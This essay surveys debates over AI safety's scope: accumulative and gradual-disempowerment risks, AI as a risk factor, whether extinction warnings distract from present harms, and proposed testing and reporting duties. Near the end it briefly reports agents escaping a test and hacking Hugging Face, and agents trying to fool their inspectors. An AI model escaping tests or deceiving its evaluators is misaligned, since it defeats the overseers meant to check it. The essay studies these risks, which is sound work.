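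This story has a decisive moment, because survivors could date the collapse to the night the lights went out. Ord could therefore accept it as an existential catastrophe by his own definition, and treat the earlier harms as the reason the attack did so much damage. He also knows that a global danger can build up slowly, since he has described climate change as "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". His disagreement with Kasirzadeh is mostly about causes, and where people trying to prevent a catastrophe should look for them.

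The disagreement becomes one about definition only if humanity could lose its prospects without a sudden event. Even a slow decline might have a last day on which recovery was still possible, whether or not anyone noticed it. If "decisive" in Ord's definition means a point of no return, such a decline could qualify. If it means abrupt, the definition leaves out outcomes that would be just as bad for everyone who lived through them, and it is hard to see why speed should matter so much.

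Li and colleagues also use the phrase "accumulative risk" in their work on chatbots, but they don't claim that the gradual harms they describe are as severe as an existential catastrophe. Their work therefore isn't evidence for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

### From everyday harm to collapse

The case for acting now on present-day harms depends on five premises, and the support for them differs a lot.

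| Premise | Main support |
|---|---|
| Present-day harms weaken institutions | Some evidence, much of it about surveillance |
| The harms interact and make one another worse | Analogy with power grids and financial markets |
| Beyond some threshold, society cannot recover | Analogy with climate change and smaller social collapses |
| Current trends could reach the threshold | A constructed scenario |
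| Acting early is cheaper or more effective | A few historical cases, and the other four premises |

There is good evidence that deployed systems hurt people, but much less evidence that these harms weaken institutions. Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and Poland's use of the Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. Both cases support the claim that surveillance can damage a democracy, but they are weak evidence about AI, since spyware can do this without it. She also cites research on people who censor themselves because they think somebody is watching, including qualitative work, such as interviews, in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Such research can show that people censor themselves, but not how much this weakens a country's institutions.

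Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the distinction matters. Some of its victims may never trust a government letter again, but the government agreed to repay them, as a working institution does after a mistake. To establish the first premise, researchers would have to measure whether trust or competence fell after cases like this and stayed low.

Kasirzadeh supports the second premise with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a network affect one another. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. A small error by one trading program can similarly set off a chain of automatic trades. Engineers can calculate how a grid will behave because they know how much each line carries, but nobody has comparable figures for how a wave of deepfakes affects confidence in the courts.

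Interactions can also reduce harm. Someone fooled by one fake video may check the next one more carefully, or may stop believing real videos, which is closer to what Kasirzadeh fears. Both reactions are plausible, and we can't learn from the analogy with a power grid which is more common.

Small social systems have thresholds. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses this standard example to show how beliefs can produce the outcome that people fear. But an existential catastrophe requires a worldwide and permanent collapse, which is much more than the failure of a bank or even a state.

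Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, it gives little reason to expect recovery to fail, because most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered. Close connections also let undamaged countries send food, money and engineers to damaged ones, unless all countries are in trouble at once, as they are in her scenario.

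Her paper mentions a weaker version, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which doesn't require the damage to be permanent. A collapse that killed millions of people and took 50 years to repair would count. This version is much easier to defend, and a government would have almost as much reason to prevent such a collapse as a permanent one.

The fourth premise depends most heavily on the scenario. The loss of 40% of jobs by 2040 and the failure of governments to compensate the people who lost them are parts of the story, not forecasts. Suppose the collapse required the attack on the grids and also required all five of her groups of harm (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights) to become severe. If each of these six had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all six would be one in 64. The real figure could be higher, since some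 of these harms would make others more likely and different combinations might be just as bad. It could also be far lower, because nobody knows whether 50% is close to right.

Kasirzadeh concludes only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She leaves the value of the critical threshold to other work, and lists early warning signs and the mathematics of combining many small risks among the open problems. Others have since cited her paper in support of stronger claims. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) connects it to declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI, and describes these as "likely to have cascading dynamics leading to catastrophic transitions". Kasirzadeh argued that such a path was possible, not that it was likely. Grey and Segerie also divide systemic risks into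 decisive and accumulative ones, and put mass unemployment and the erosion of public knowledge in the second group. This classification helps people think of risks, but it isn't evidence that they will occur.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička thinks the scenario leaves out most of what societies do when a technology hurts them. In Jedlička's reading, Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes risks worse, and the people in the scenario look on as their society heads for disaster. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects such resistance to redirect the technology, with different results in different places. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States,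 while the Chinese government has tighter control over companies.

This criticism of the story set in 2040 is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk has a zigzag line to allow for partial recoveries. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, but the government responds with more surveillance, so resistance in her paper mostly fails.

Events in 2026 partly support Jedlička. For example, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal strengthened the case for an AI safety law there. But people were responding to a specific incident with an identifiable culprit. A slow decline in trust might produce no such incident, and people who have stopped trusting officials may not agree on what to demand from them.

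Resistance does not make the future safe either. Jedlička thinks it could lead to violent conflict within or between countries, and that governments might suppress it and make existing arrangements harder to change. The paper uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by people's *expectation* of very advanced AI, perhaps before the technology exists. On this view, Kasirzadeh is wrong mainly about how smooth the path would be, because a society could still end up in serious trouble by fighting over AI instead of submitting to it.

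The same history suggests that early action may be worth more. Jedlička recalls Britain's "gauge war", in which railway companies used incompatible track widths until Parliament settled the matter in 1846. Changing the width costs far more once thousands of miles of track exist. AI could be similar. It is easier for a government to set rules for appeals before it buys benefits software than to rebuild a system that every office depends on.

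But slowness can also be a reason to wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a related argument, argues that a gradual danger becomes easier to understand as it develops, and that people will have better AI to help them deal with it. An attempted takeover by AI might leave no time for this. Waiting makes sense if people can see the danger coming and still change course. Kasirzadeh's critics can't be sure of either, since nobody has identified the warning signs. Her supporters don't know where the threshold is, so they can't say which harms to fix first.

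### AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes a weaker claim that needs no threshold. An existential risk *factor*, another of Ord's terms, may not itself threaten humanity's future, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries fighting it might use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

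An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a war this century. If it happens, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 2%, and otherwise it is 0.2%. The total risk is

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.2% = 0.38%

Now suppose AI raises the chance of war to 15% and changes nothing else. The total becomes

0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 0.2% = 0.47%

The risk has risen by almost a quarter, although no AI system has attacked anyone or escaped control.

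Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen concentrate on how AI changes power relations and the security of information. Countries that believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are in a race may cut back on safety precautions, build autonomous weapons or refuse to cooperate on other dangers. Their paper also describes companies that can put pressure on governments. In 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a law that would have made it pay for their content, though the two sides eventually reached an agreement.

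Much of this was conjecture when the paper appeared. Some of it now has better support, such as the worry about China that held up President Trump's order on frontier models, and the chatbot's error that reportedly almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. A boarding might not have led to war, let alone nuclear war, but the chatbot's mistake was an ordinary error by a deployed system, and it plausibly raised the chance of a conflict between two nuclear powers for a few hours.

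The risk-factor argument is incomplete, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge, because AI may also reduce existential risks and they don't try to work out the net effect. In the invented example, suppose AI also helps researchers prevent pandemics and so halves the risk in a century without a great-power war, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The total risk falls to 0.385%, almost exactly where it started. The extra risk of war would still be worth removing, but AI would not have made humanity's position much worse overall.

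The argument also supports only part of the wide scope. A false intelligence report can affect the chance of war. It is much less clear how a sexual deepfake of a schoolteacher could, although it may ruin the teacher's life. Somebody who widened the scope of AI safety only because of risk factors would work on military errors, election propaganda and perhaps mass surveillance, but leave many other harms to others. Competition between states is one of the most important factors on the list, but it doesn't harm anyone until it leads to something else.

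### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario and the risk-factor argument both begin with AI doing something wrong. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger they call gradual disempowerment, which could develop even if every product worked well. As AI replaces people's work and judgement in the economy, culture and government, people could lose influence over the systems they depend on and eventually be unable to regain it.

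The argument is that those systems serve people because they depend on people. A government needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to defend it, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Companies need employees. Cultures have also had to keep people alive and productive, because a group whose customs ruin its members tends not to last. If AI does the work, these reasons weaken. This doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Competition may be enough, since a company or country that keeps people in charge could fall behind one that doesn't.

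Suppose a benefits office replaces its staff with software that is faster, fairer and almost never wrong. Nobody suffers a present-day harm, and claimants are better off. Other benefits offices, tax authorities, courts and the police then do the same. Years later, the government wants to cut benefits. Claimants have no jobs, so they can't strike. The state no longer needs their taxes, and there are no officials left who might refuse to carry out the cuts. Claimants can still vote, but they have lost most of their other ways to put pressure on the government.

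Fixing present-day harms wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment and might even speed it up, because people hand over more decisions to systems they have good reason to trust. Gradual disempowerment is therefore an awkward argument for the wide scope, since it gives a reason to look beyond cyberattacks and biological weapons but not much reason to start with biased or dangerous products.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests one connection with everyday use through *situational* disempowerment, in which relying on an assistant leaves somebody with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements that aren't really their own. Teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If such teams win because they are cheaper, but their work reflects the assistants' distortions, more and more of the economy and culture could drift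 away from what people value. This connection is still a hypothesis, because *Who's in Charge?* treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything that happens between one user and a chatbot.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed objections. It argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the companies and can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. Some people would own much more than others, so the likely result is extreme concentration of power rather than everyone losing power. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough to make a deal. All this assumes that developers have succeeded in making AI do what people intend. If they haven't, the danger is the familiar one of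 misaligned AI. As an explicit guess, the notes put scenarios in which everyone loses power despite such success at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

A defender could reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can't. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax agency is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the government spends the money. This example is imperfect because English kings resisted losing their power, and one was beheaded.

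Even if the objection is right, it isn't very comforting for most people. If a few hundred owners and officials keep control of everything, the other eight billion people are disempowered in any ordinary sense. But laws on who may own and command powerful AI would then be a more important remedy than efforts to keep humans in every job.

Some later writers think the broader danger remains despite the criticism. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight ways people could permanently lose power even if they know how to build AI they can shut down and have superhuman advisers that aren't plotting against them. The scenarios are idealised, so they show that this outcome is conceivable but not how probable it is. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem and knows of no good solution.

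Jedlička's objection about resistance also applies here, but with less force. Strikes work because employers need workers, and the worry is that employers will stop needing them. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to hold back any revolution. Resistance would have to come earlier, while people's labour was still needed. Jedlička thinks this is possible, partly because many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals who may be good at organising.

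In 2026 nobody could say with much precision how far gradual disempowerment had gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it, even for military systems alone, and suggests that long-term studies might then detect it early. Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include finding the tipping points and distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. A benefits office with no human staff, for example, might be either kind.

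### Two societies and one attack

Two hypothetical countries are equal in size and wealth. In the first, most people believe the main news programmes, obey the courts and assume that officials usually tell the truth. The second was once like this, but after years of deepfakes, wrongful debts and automated refusals that nobody could explain, people there trust almost nothing they haven't seen themselves.

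The same attacker uses AI to shut down the water supply and the hospitals' computers in both countries on the same morning. Officials tell people to boil their water, stay off the roads and leave the remaining hospital beds to the most seriously ill. In the first country, nearly everyone follows this advice. In the second, many people think the announcement is fake, and others suspect that officials are keeping the clean water for themselves. People drink from the taps and fill the hospitals. A court orders a private company to release its stock of bottled water, but the company ignores the order.

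We can see when trust makes the difference by scoring each country's ability to recover. The first country starts at 100 and the second at 70. We assume that a country rebuilds if it has at least 30 points left after an attack and keeps declining otherwise.

| Size of the attack | First country (100) | Second country (70) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80: recovers | 50: recovers |
| 50 points | 50: recovers | 20: collapses |
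| 80 points | 20: collapses | Below 0: collapses |

Both countries survive any attack of up to 40 points, and both collapse after one of more than 70. Earlier harm affects whether a country survives only when the attack is between those sizes. If most serious attacks are in that range, repairing trust could save as many lives as better cyber defence. If they are usually much larger or much smaller, trust will rarely determine whether a country survives, although it will still affect how many people drink the water.

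The case supports a modest version of Kasirzadeh's view. Two identical attacks can have very different results because of harm from years before, and someone who looked only at the attack would miss much of the explanation. The case also gives people who want to focus on security a reason to care about the second country's courts and news. But they can point out that stopping the attacker would have saved both countries, and that this might have been easier than repairing a decade of lost trust.

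The example also depends on several unproven assumptions. It attributes the second country's distrust to AI, although corruption or a recession might have contributed more. It assumes that there is a threshold and that the damage lasts until the attack. It leaves out help that other countries could send, such as water tankers.

Trust might even help the attacker. Suppose the AI also sends everyone a message in the health minister's voice, telling them to drink as much tap water as they can before the supply runs out. People in the first country would be more likely to do it. A country is protected when its people trust sources that deserve it and have some way of telling which ones those are.

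## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

A government that took the example of the two countries seriously would improve its cyber defences and also fix its benefits software. Many critics of the narrow scope doubt that governments will do both, because they think talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. "Distracts" can mean at least three things:

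- Warnings about catastrophe make the public less worried about present-day harms.
- They divert money, researchers and political time from those harms.
- They help AI companies, by making their products look powerful and by postponing regulation.

These claims need different evidence. A company could profit from frightening people even if nobody stopped worrying about deepfakes, and a ministry could stop funding work on bias without any change in public opinion.

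### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

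Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Significant after adjustment? |
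|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short (p = 0.051) |
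| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Their concern about immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose a little.

The exception is the May experiment, where people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points. That drop is larger than most of the other effects and is what critics would predict, but it did not recur in June. Judging by its p-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as May's therefore looks unlikely, but the experiments can't exclude a small one.

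People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a smaller survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, which asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 risks. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more severe. The researchers may be unrepresentative, since only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part. But the voters' answers suggest that ordinary people can fairly easily worry about both kinds of risk.

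In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. That is a careful reading of the experimental results. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than the experiments can support, concluding that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true".

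The experiment compared people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing. But a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page may drop a story about a wrongful arrest that would have worried its readers. To test for this, we would have to compare the extinction headlines with the headlines they replaced. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate deepfakes and extinction nine out of ten each, but a minister with time for one bill has to pick. And reading five headlines in one afternoon is weak evidence of what years of coverage would do.

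Most importantly, the public doesn't allocate research grants or write summit agendas. Officials could neglect present-day harms even if voters remained as worried about them as ever.

### Papers, staff and money

Critics who say work on catastrophe diverts resources can cite several counts of what researchers work on. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and known problems, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "sycophancy". Weighted by each institution's share of the authors, the matching papers made up 4% of the companies' total (67 papers) and 6% of the universities' (217 papers). Only six of the corporate papers dealt with effects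 on behaviour, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

These percentages are low for companies with hundreds of millions of users, but they are shares of all research on generative AI. Only 16% of the companies' papers were about safety or reliability of any kind. If something is crowding out research on hospitals and misinformation, the other 84% is a more obvious candidate than work on catastrophe. The keywords are also a rough guide. Those for effects on behaviour include "reward-hacking", a common concern among people who study catastrophic risk, but not "suicide" or "loneliness".

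Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology, which they think led researchers to look for danger inside the model instead of in how people use it. Their counts don't show how much each cause contributed. They note that alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful, so a company unconcerned about extinction would still have had reason to fund it. Companies also have a reason not to publish evidence that their products hurt people, since plaintiffs could use it.

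In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models. They scored each from 0 (nothing) to 3 (full detail) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method, because an outside evaluation is counted only if somebody did one.

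Reporting on bias and the environment declined, though unevenly. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 the next quarter. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that bias was not a priority in "the current political climate" and that "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations tend to happen only if they help the business or regulation requires them. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Some complained about a lack of staff or good methods. Reuel and colleagues don't discuss competition from work on catastrophic risks as a reason. They also left evaluations of subjects such as biosecurity out of their data, so nobody can use it to check whether reporting on catastrophe grew while reporting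 on bias shrank.

Academic research gives even less support to the idea that either safety or ethics has deprived the other of attention. Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as mixed. The closeness of the first two counts depends partly on their choice of conferences, which included two devoted to ethics and society and only one devoted to security. Together, these papers were about 6% of the 102,329 that the conferences published, so both fields are small compared with the rest of AI research.

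The finding that most collaborations stay within one camp is evidence that the camps work separately, but it doesn't show that one takes attention from the other. Historians rarely write papers with chemists, but chemistry isn't why history departments are short of money. Separation may do harm in other ways. For example, a researcher testing whether a chatbot manipulates its operators may never meet someone who has studied how it manipulates lonely users.

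Funding figures would be more direct evidence, but they would depend heavily on what one counted. A bank's fraud team works on a present-day harm that is also a security risk, and a company's content moderators may cost more than all its published research. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. This is evidence against a collapse in their funding, but it doesn't show how much they would have received otherwise.

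### What a small share leaves open

A fall in the share of researchers studying present harms is poor evidence that work on catastrophic risks has taken attention from those harms. A hypothetical company starts with 100 researchers, of whom 10 study harm from its deployed products and 5 study catastrophic risks. Three years later it has 300 researchers, with 12 on deployed products and 30 on catastrophic risks. The share working on deployed products has fallen from 10% to 4% and the share working on catastrophic risks has doubled to 10%, but the number working on deployed products has risen by two.

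This looks like displacement, although two more people work on deployed products than before. Whether the people who study present-day harms lost anything depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the 25 new posts on catastrophic risks. If it would have hired 25 engineers to make the product faster, they lost nothing. If it would have divided the posts between the two risk teams in their original proportions, about 17 would have gone to deployed products, which is a large loss. We can't tell from the published counts which of these is closer to the truth.

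Comparing companies is a rough way to avoid this problem. If fear of catastrophe displaced work on present-day harms, the companies that talk most about catastrophe should report least about bias. Reuel and colleagues' average scores for bias are 2.0 for Google, 1.5 for Meta, 1.47 for OpenAI and 1.22 for Anthropic, which loosely fits the claim. But Mistral, a French developer not known for warning about extinction, averages 0.27. Meta's reporting on bias also declined to vague mentions in its latest release, and Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, was publicly sceptical about existential risk. This is only a weak test because the companies differ in so many other ways, but it provides little support for the displacement claim.

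In politics, attention to catastrophe more plausibly takes attention from present harms, because summits are short and institutes have fixed budgets. The organisers of Britain's two-day AI summit in 2023 left bias off the agenda, and the country's AI institute later dropped the subject.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that speculative catastrophes dominated the summit and a parallel process run by the G7 group of rich countries. They say this produced a "visibility gap" between the risks officials discussed and the harms people were suffering. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 kinds, from discrimination to the use of natural resources.

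The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of harms by 2023, which makes it hard to argue that talk of extinction had stopped people from studying them. Any gap was between what researchers knew and what officials put on the agenda, and the review didn't measure the agenda. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues raise a separate problem, which doesn't depend on the total amount of attention. A company whose hiring software turns out to be racist, they observe, may see mainly a risk to its reputation, while other people see a violation of rights. If the people whom AI harms most rarely take part in the discussion, officials may define the risks badly even when they have plenty of time.

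### Whether warnings are a sales pitch

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that AI insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment, since a machine that could destroy everyone must also be worth a large share of society's resources. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball similarly describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everybody else.

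Swoboda and colleagues set out this line of thought as a formal argument, drawing on newspaper articles, blogs and a *Nature* editorial. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
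4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Their reply on investment is convincing. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about catastrophe. They also point out that executives have dominated policy in many industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. This shows that executives don't need talk of extinction to get a minister's attention, but it doesn't explain why AI executives have played risks up. Marketing and sincere fear are both possible explanations.

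The reply about companies steering the debate is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues mention whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about risks, and infer that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company could easily silence its staff about particular failures while its chief executive gave speeches about the distant future.

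Their reply about politicians has weakened the most since they made it. In January 2025, they could point out that California's governor had just vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes, and that President Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud. Since then, California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk, and President Trump's order on frontier models sets its threshold by cyber capabilities alone. Most state AI laws still deal with everyday harms, but the claim that politicians concentrate on future dangers is more plausible now than it was then.

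Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum, and concern about one risk can draw attention to others. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, since work such as removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. They fairly conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though its claim may still be true. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Readers who give less weight to AI companies' warnings because of their source would, to be consistent, have to treat this analysis the same way, though Uuk's affiliation is no reason to dismiss it.

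A warning can be correct even if the company giving it profits from it, and someone with nothing to sell can check it. On cyberattacks, the British government's tests of OpenAI's models largely confirmed the company's own assessment. No similar test could settle whether warnings about extinction are correct, so suspicion about the motives behind them is more reasonable.

The White House's reaction to Anthropic's announcement about Mythos helps test the claim that such warnings are a way to postpone regulation. The warning initially prompted talk of licensing AI models and made regulation more likely. Ordinary lobbying helped to weaken the order that followed. Critics can still point out that the order doesn't cover privacy or discrimination, so the warning may have influenced which harms the government regulated even though it didn't prevent regulation.

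### The argument on the left

Critics of the AI industry disagree about whether to use its warnings or dismiss them. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* published both views within a few days in September 2026. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe, because AI is already doing damage across society. He also argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology are more likely to trust its mistakes.

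If this is right, hype adds directly to present-day harm as well as taking up attention. The false report about the Chinese ship could be an example, since an analyst trusted a chatbot with a judgement it got wrong. However, different kinds of exaggeration can have different effects. Telling an officer that AI is reliable encourages careless use, while saying that it may escape human control should encourage caution, unless the officer concludes only that AI must be very clever.

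In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips disagrees with people on the left who dismiss warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies that sell it. Phillips describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The article also describes a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules. Phillips wants organised labour and state regulation to confront the dangers together.

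Marcetic and Phillips both accept that the industry exaggerates, and neither defends it. They disagree about whether people who distrust AI companies should believe them when they call their products dangerous. Several other writers on the left have sided with Phillips. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concludes that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the companies' statements against them in its title. Garrison Lovely argues in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that managing existential risks will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power, and he counts extreme disruption of the labour market among those risks.

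These articles weaken the claim that warnings serve the companies, because a company that wanted investment would be unlikely to choose to inspire a bill that banned its most ambitious product. They don't refute the claim, since investors may listen to the warning and ignore the bill, which was only a plan in September. But the effect of a warning depends on who takes it up and what they demand.

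### Whether present harms distract from catastrophe

People worried about catastrophe sometimes make the reverse complaint, that attention to present harms takes attention from catastrophe. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* objects that critics like these want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. The editors did ask for that, but later that year the British government held a summit on the risks they wanted people to stop discussing.

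Better evidence comes from California, where Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed a law on catastrophic risk by a year. One of his reasons was that the bill ignored how people were using AI. But according to Swoboda and colleagues, he also worried about burdening the state's AI companies and holding back innovation, and he might have vetoed the bill for those reasons alone. The same gap in the evidence weakens the original distraction claim.

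Counts of papers also don't show whether one field takes attention from the other. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more papers on ethics than on safety, but that doesn't mean ethics has drawn researchers away from safety.

Talk of present-day harms can be self-serving too. While working for Meta, Clegg said that current problems deserved our full attention. Meta was giving away powerful models at the time, and strict rules about catastrophic misuse could have made that difficult. Meta's motives for focusing on current problems are as open to question as Anthropic's for warning about catastrophe.

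Public attention to present harms may increase concern about catastrophic risks from AI rather than reduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had a group who read only about immediate harms, but their article focuses on the effects of the extinction headlines. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health.

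People who want strict rules on frontier models might therefore do better to start with present-day harms. The risk is that voters will then demand protection for jobs and children, and may well get it, but care little whether an AI lab has tested its next model's ability to help people make viruses.

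## What a wider scope would require in testing, reporting and law

A government that included present-day harms in AI safety would still have to tell companies what to do about them. The practical proposals mostly involve four duties: analysing the hazards of a particular use before release, following some users for months, monitoring the product after release, and reporting patterns of harm as well as single events. Drug companies already do versions of all four. For AI, the burden would depend on how rare a harm the government wanted to find and how many private conversations somebody would have to examine to find it.

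In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh argues that AI safety should learn from aviation, medicine and nuclear power. She proposes basic safeguards for any AI system used where safety or rights are at stake, a confidential database of near misses like aviation's, expert panels that audit models and publish warnings, and investment in open-source tools for tasks such as monitoring systems after release. She and Balint Gyevnar also reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy. A wide scope would therefore fit most of the research published by then, though the review leaves out work that companies never submitted for peer review.

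Kasirzadeh considers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. She replies that aircraft inspection also started small and improved over decades of learning from failures. The comparison is imperfect because some AI agents have already tried to fool their inspectors, which aircraft don't do. But the four duties could be worth imposing even if they didn't help with superintelligence.

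### Duties before and after release

A hazard analysis starts with a setting and identifies what could go wrong there. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, distinguishes a hazard, a source of possible harm, from the harm itself. It also treats safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. Its example is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Researchers found that the software sometimes made things up, including medical treatments. Testing the model alone might reveal the invented words, but assessing the danger also requires knowing whether another doctor will read the record and act on it.

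François and colleagues use the category "inappropriate deployments" for cases in which a company releases an immature system or people misunderstand what a system can do. Nobody has to attack or abuse the system. The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship and faulty welfare software both fit this category well.

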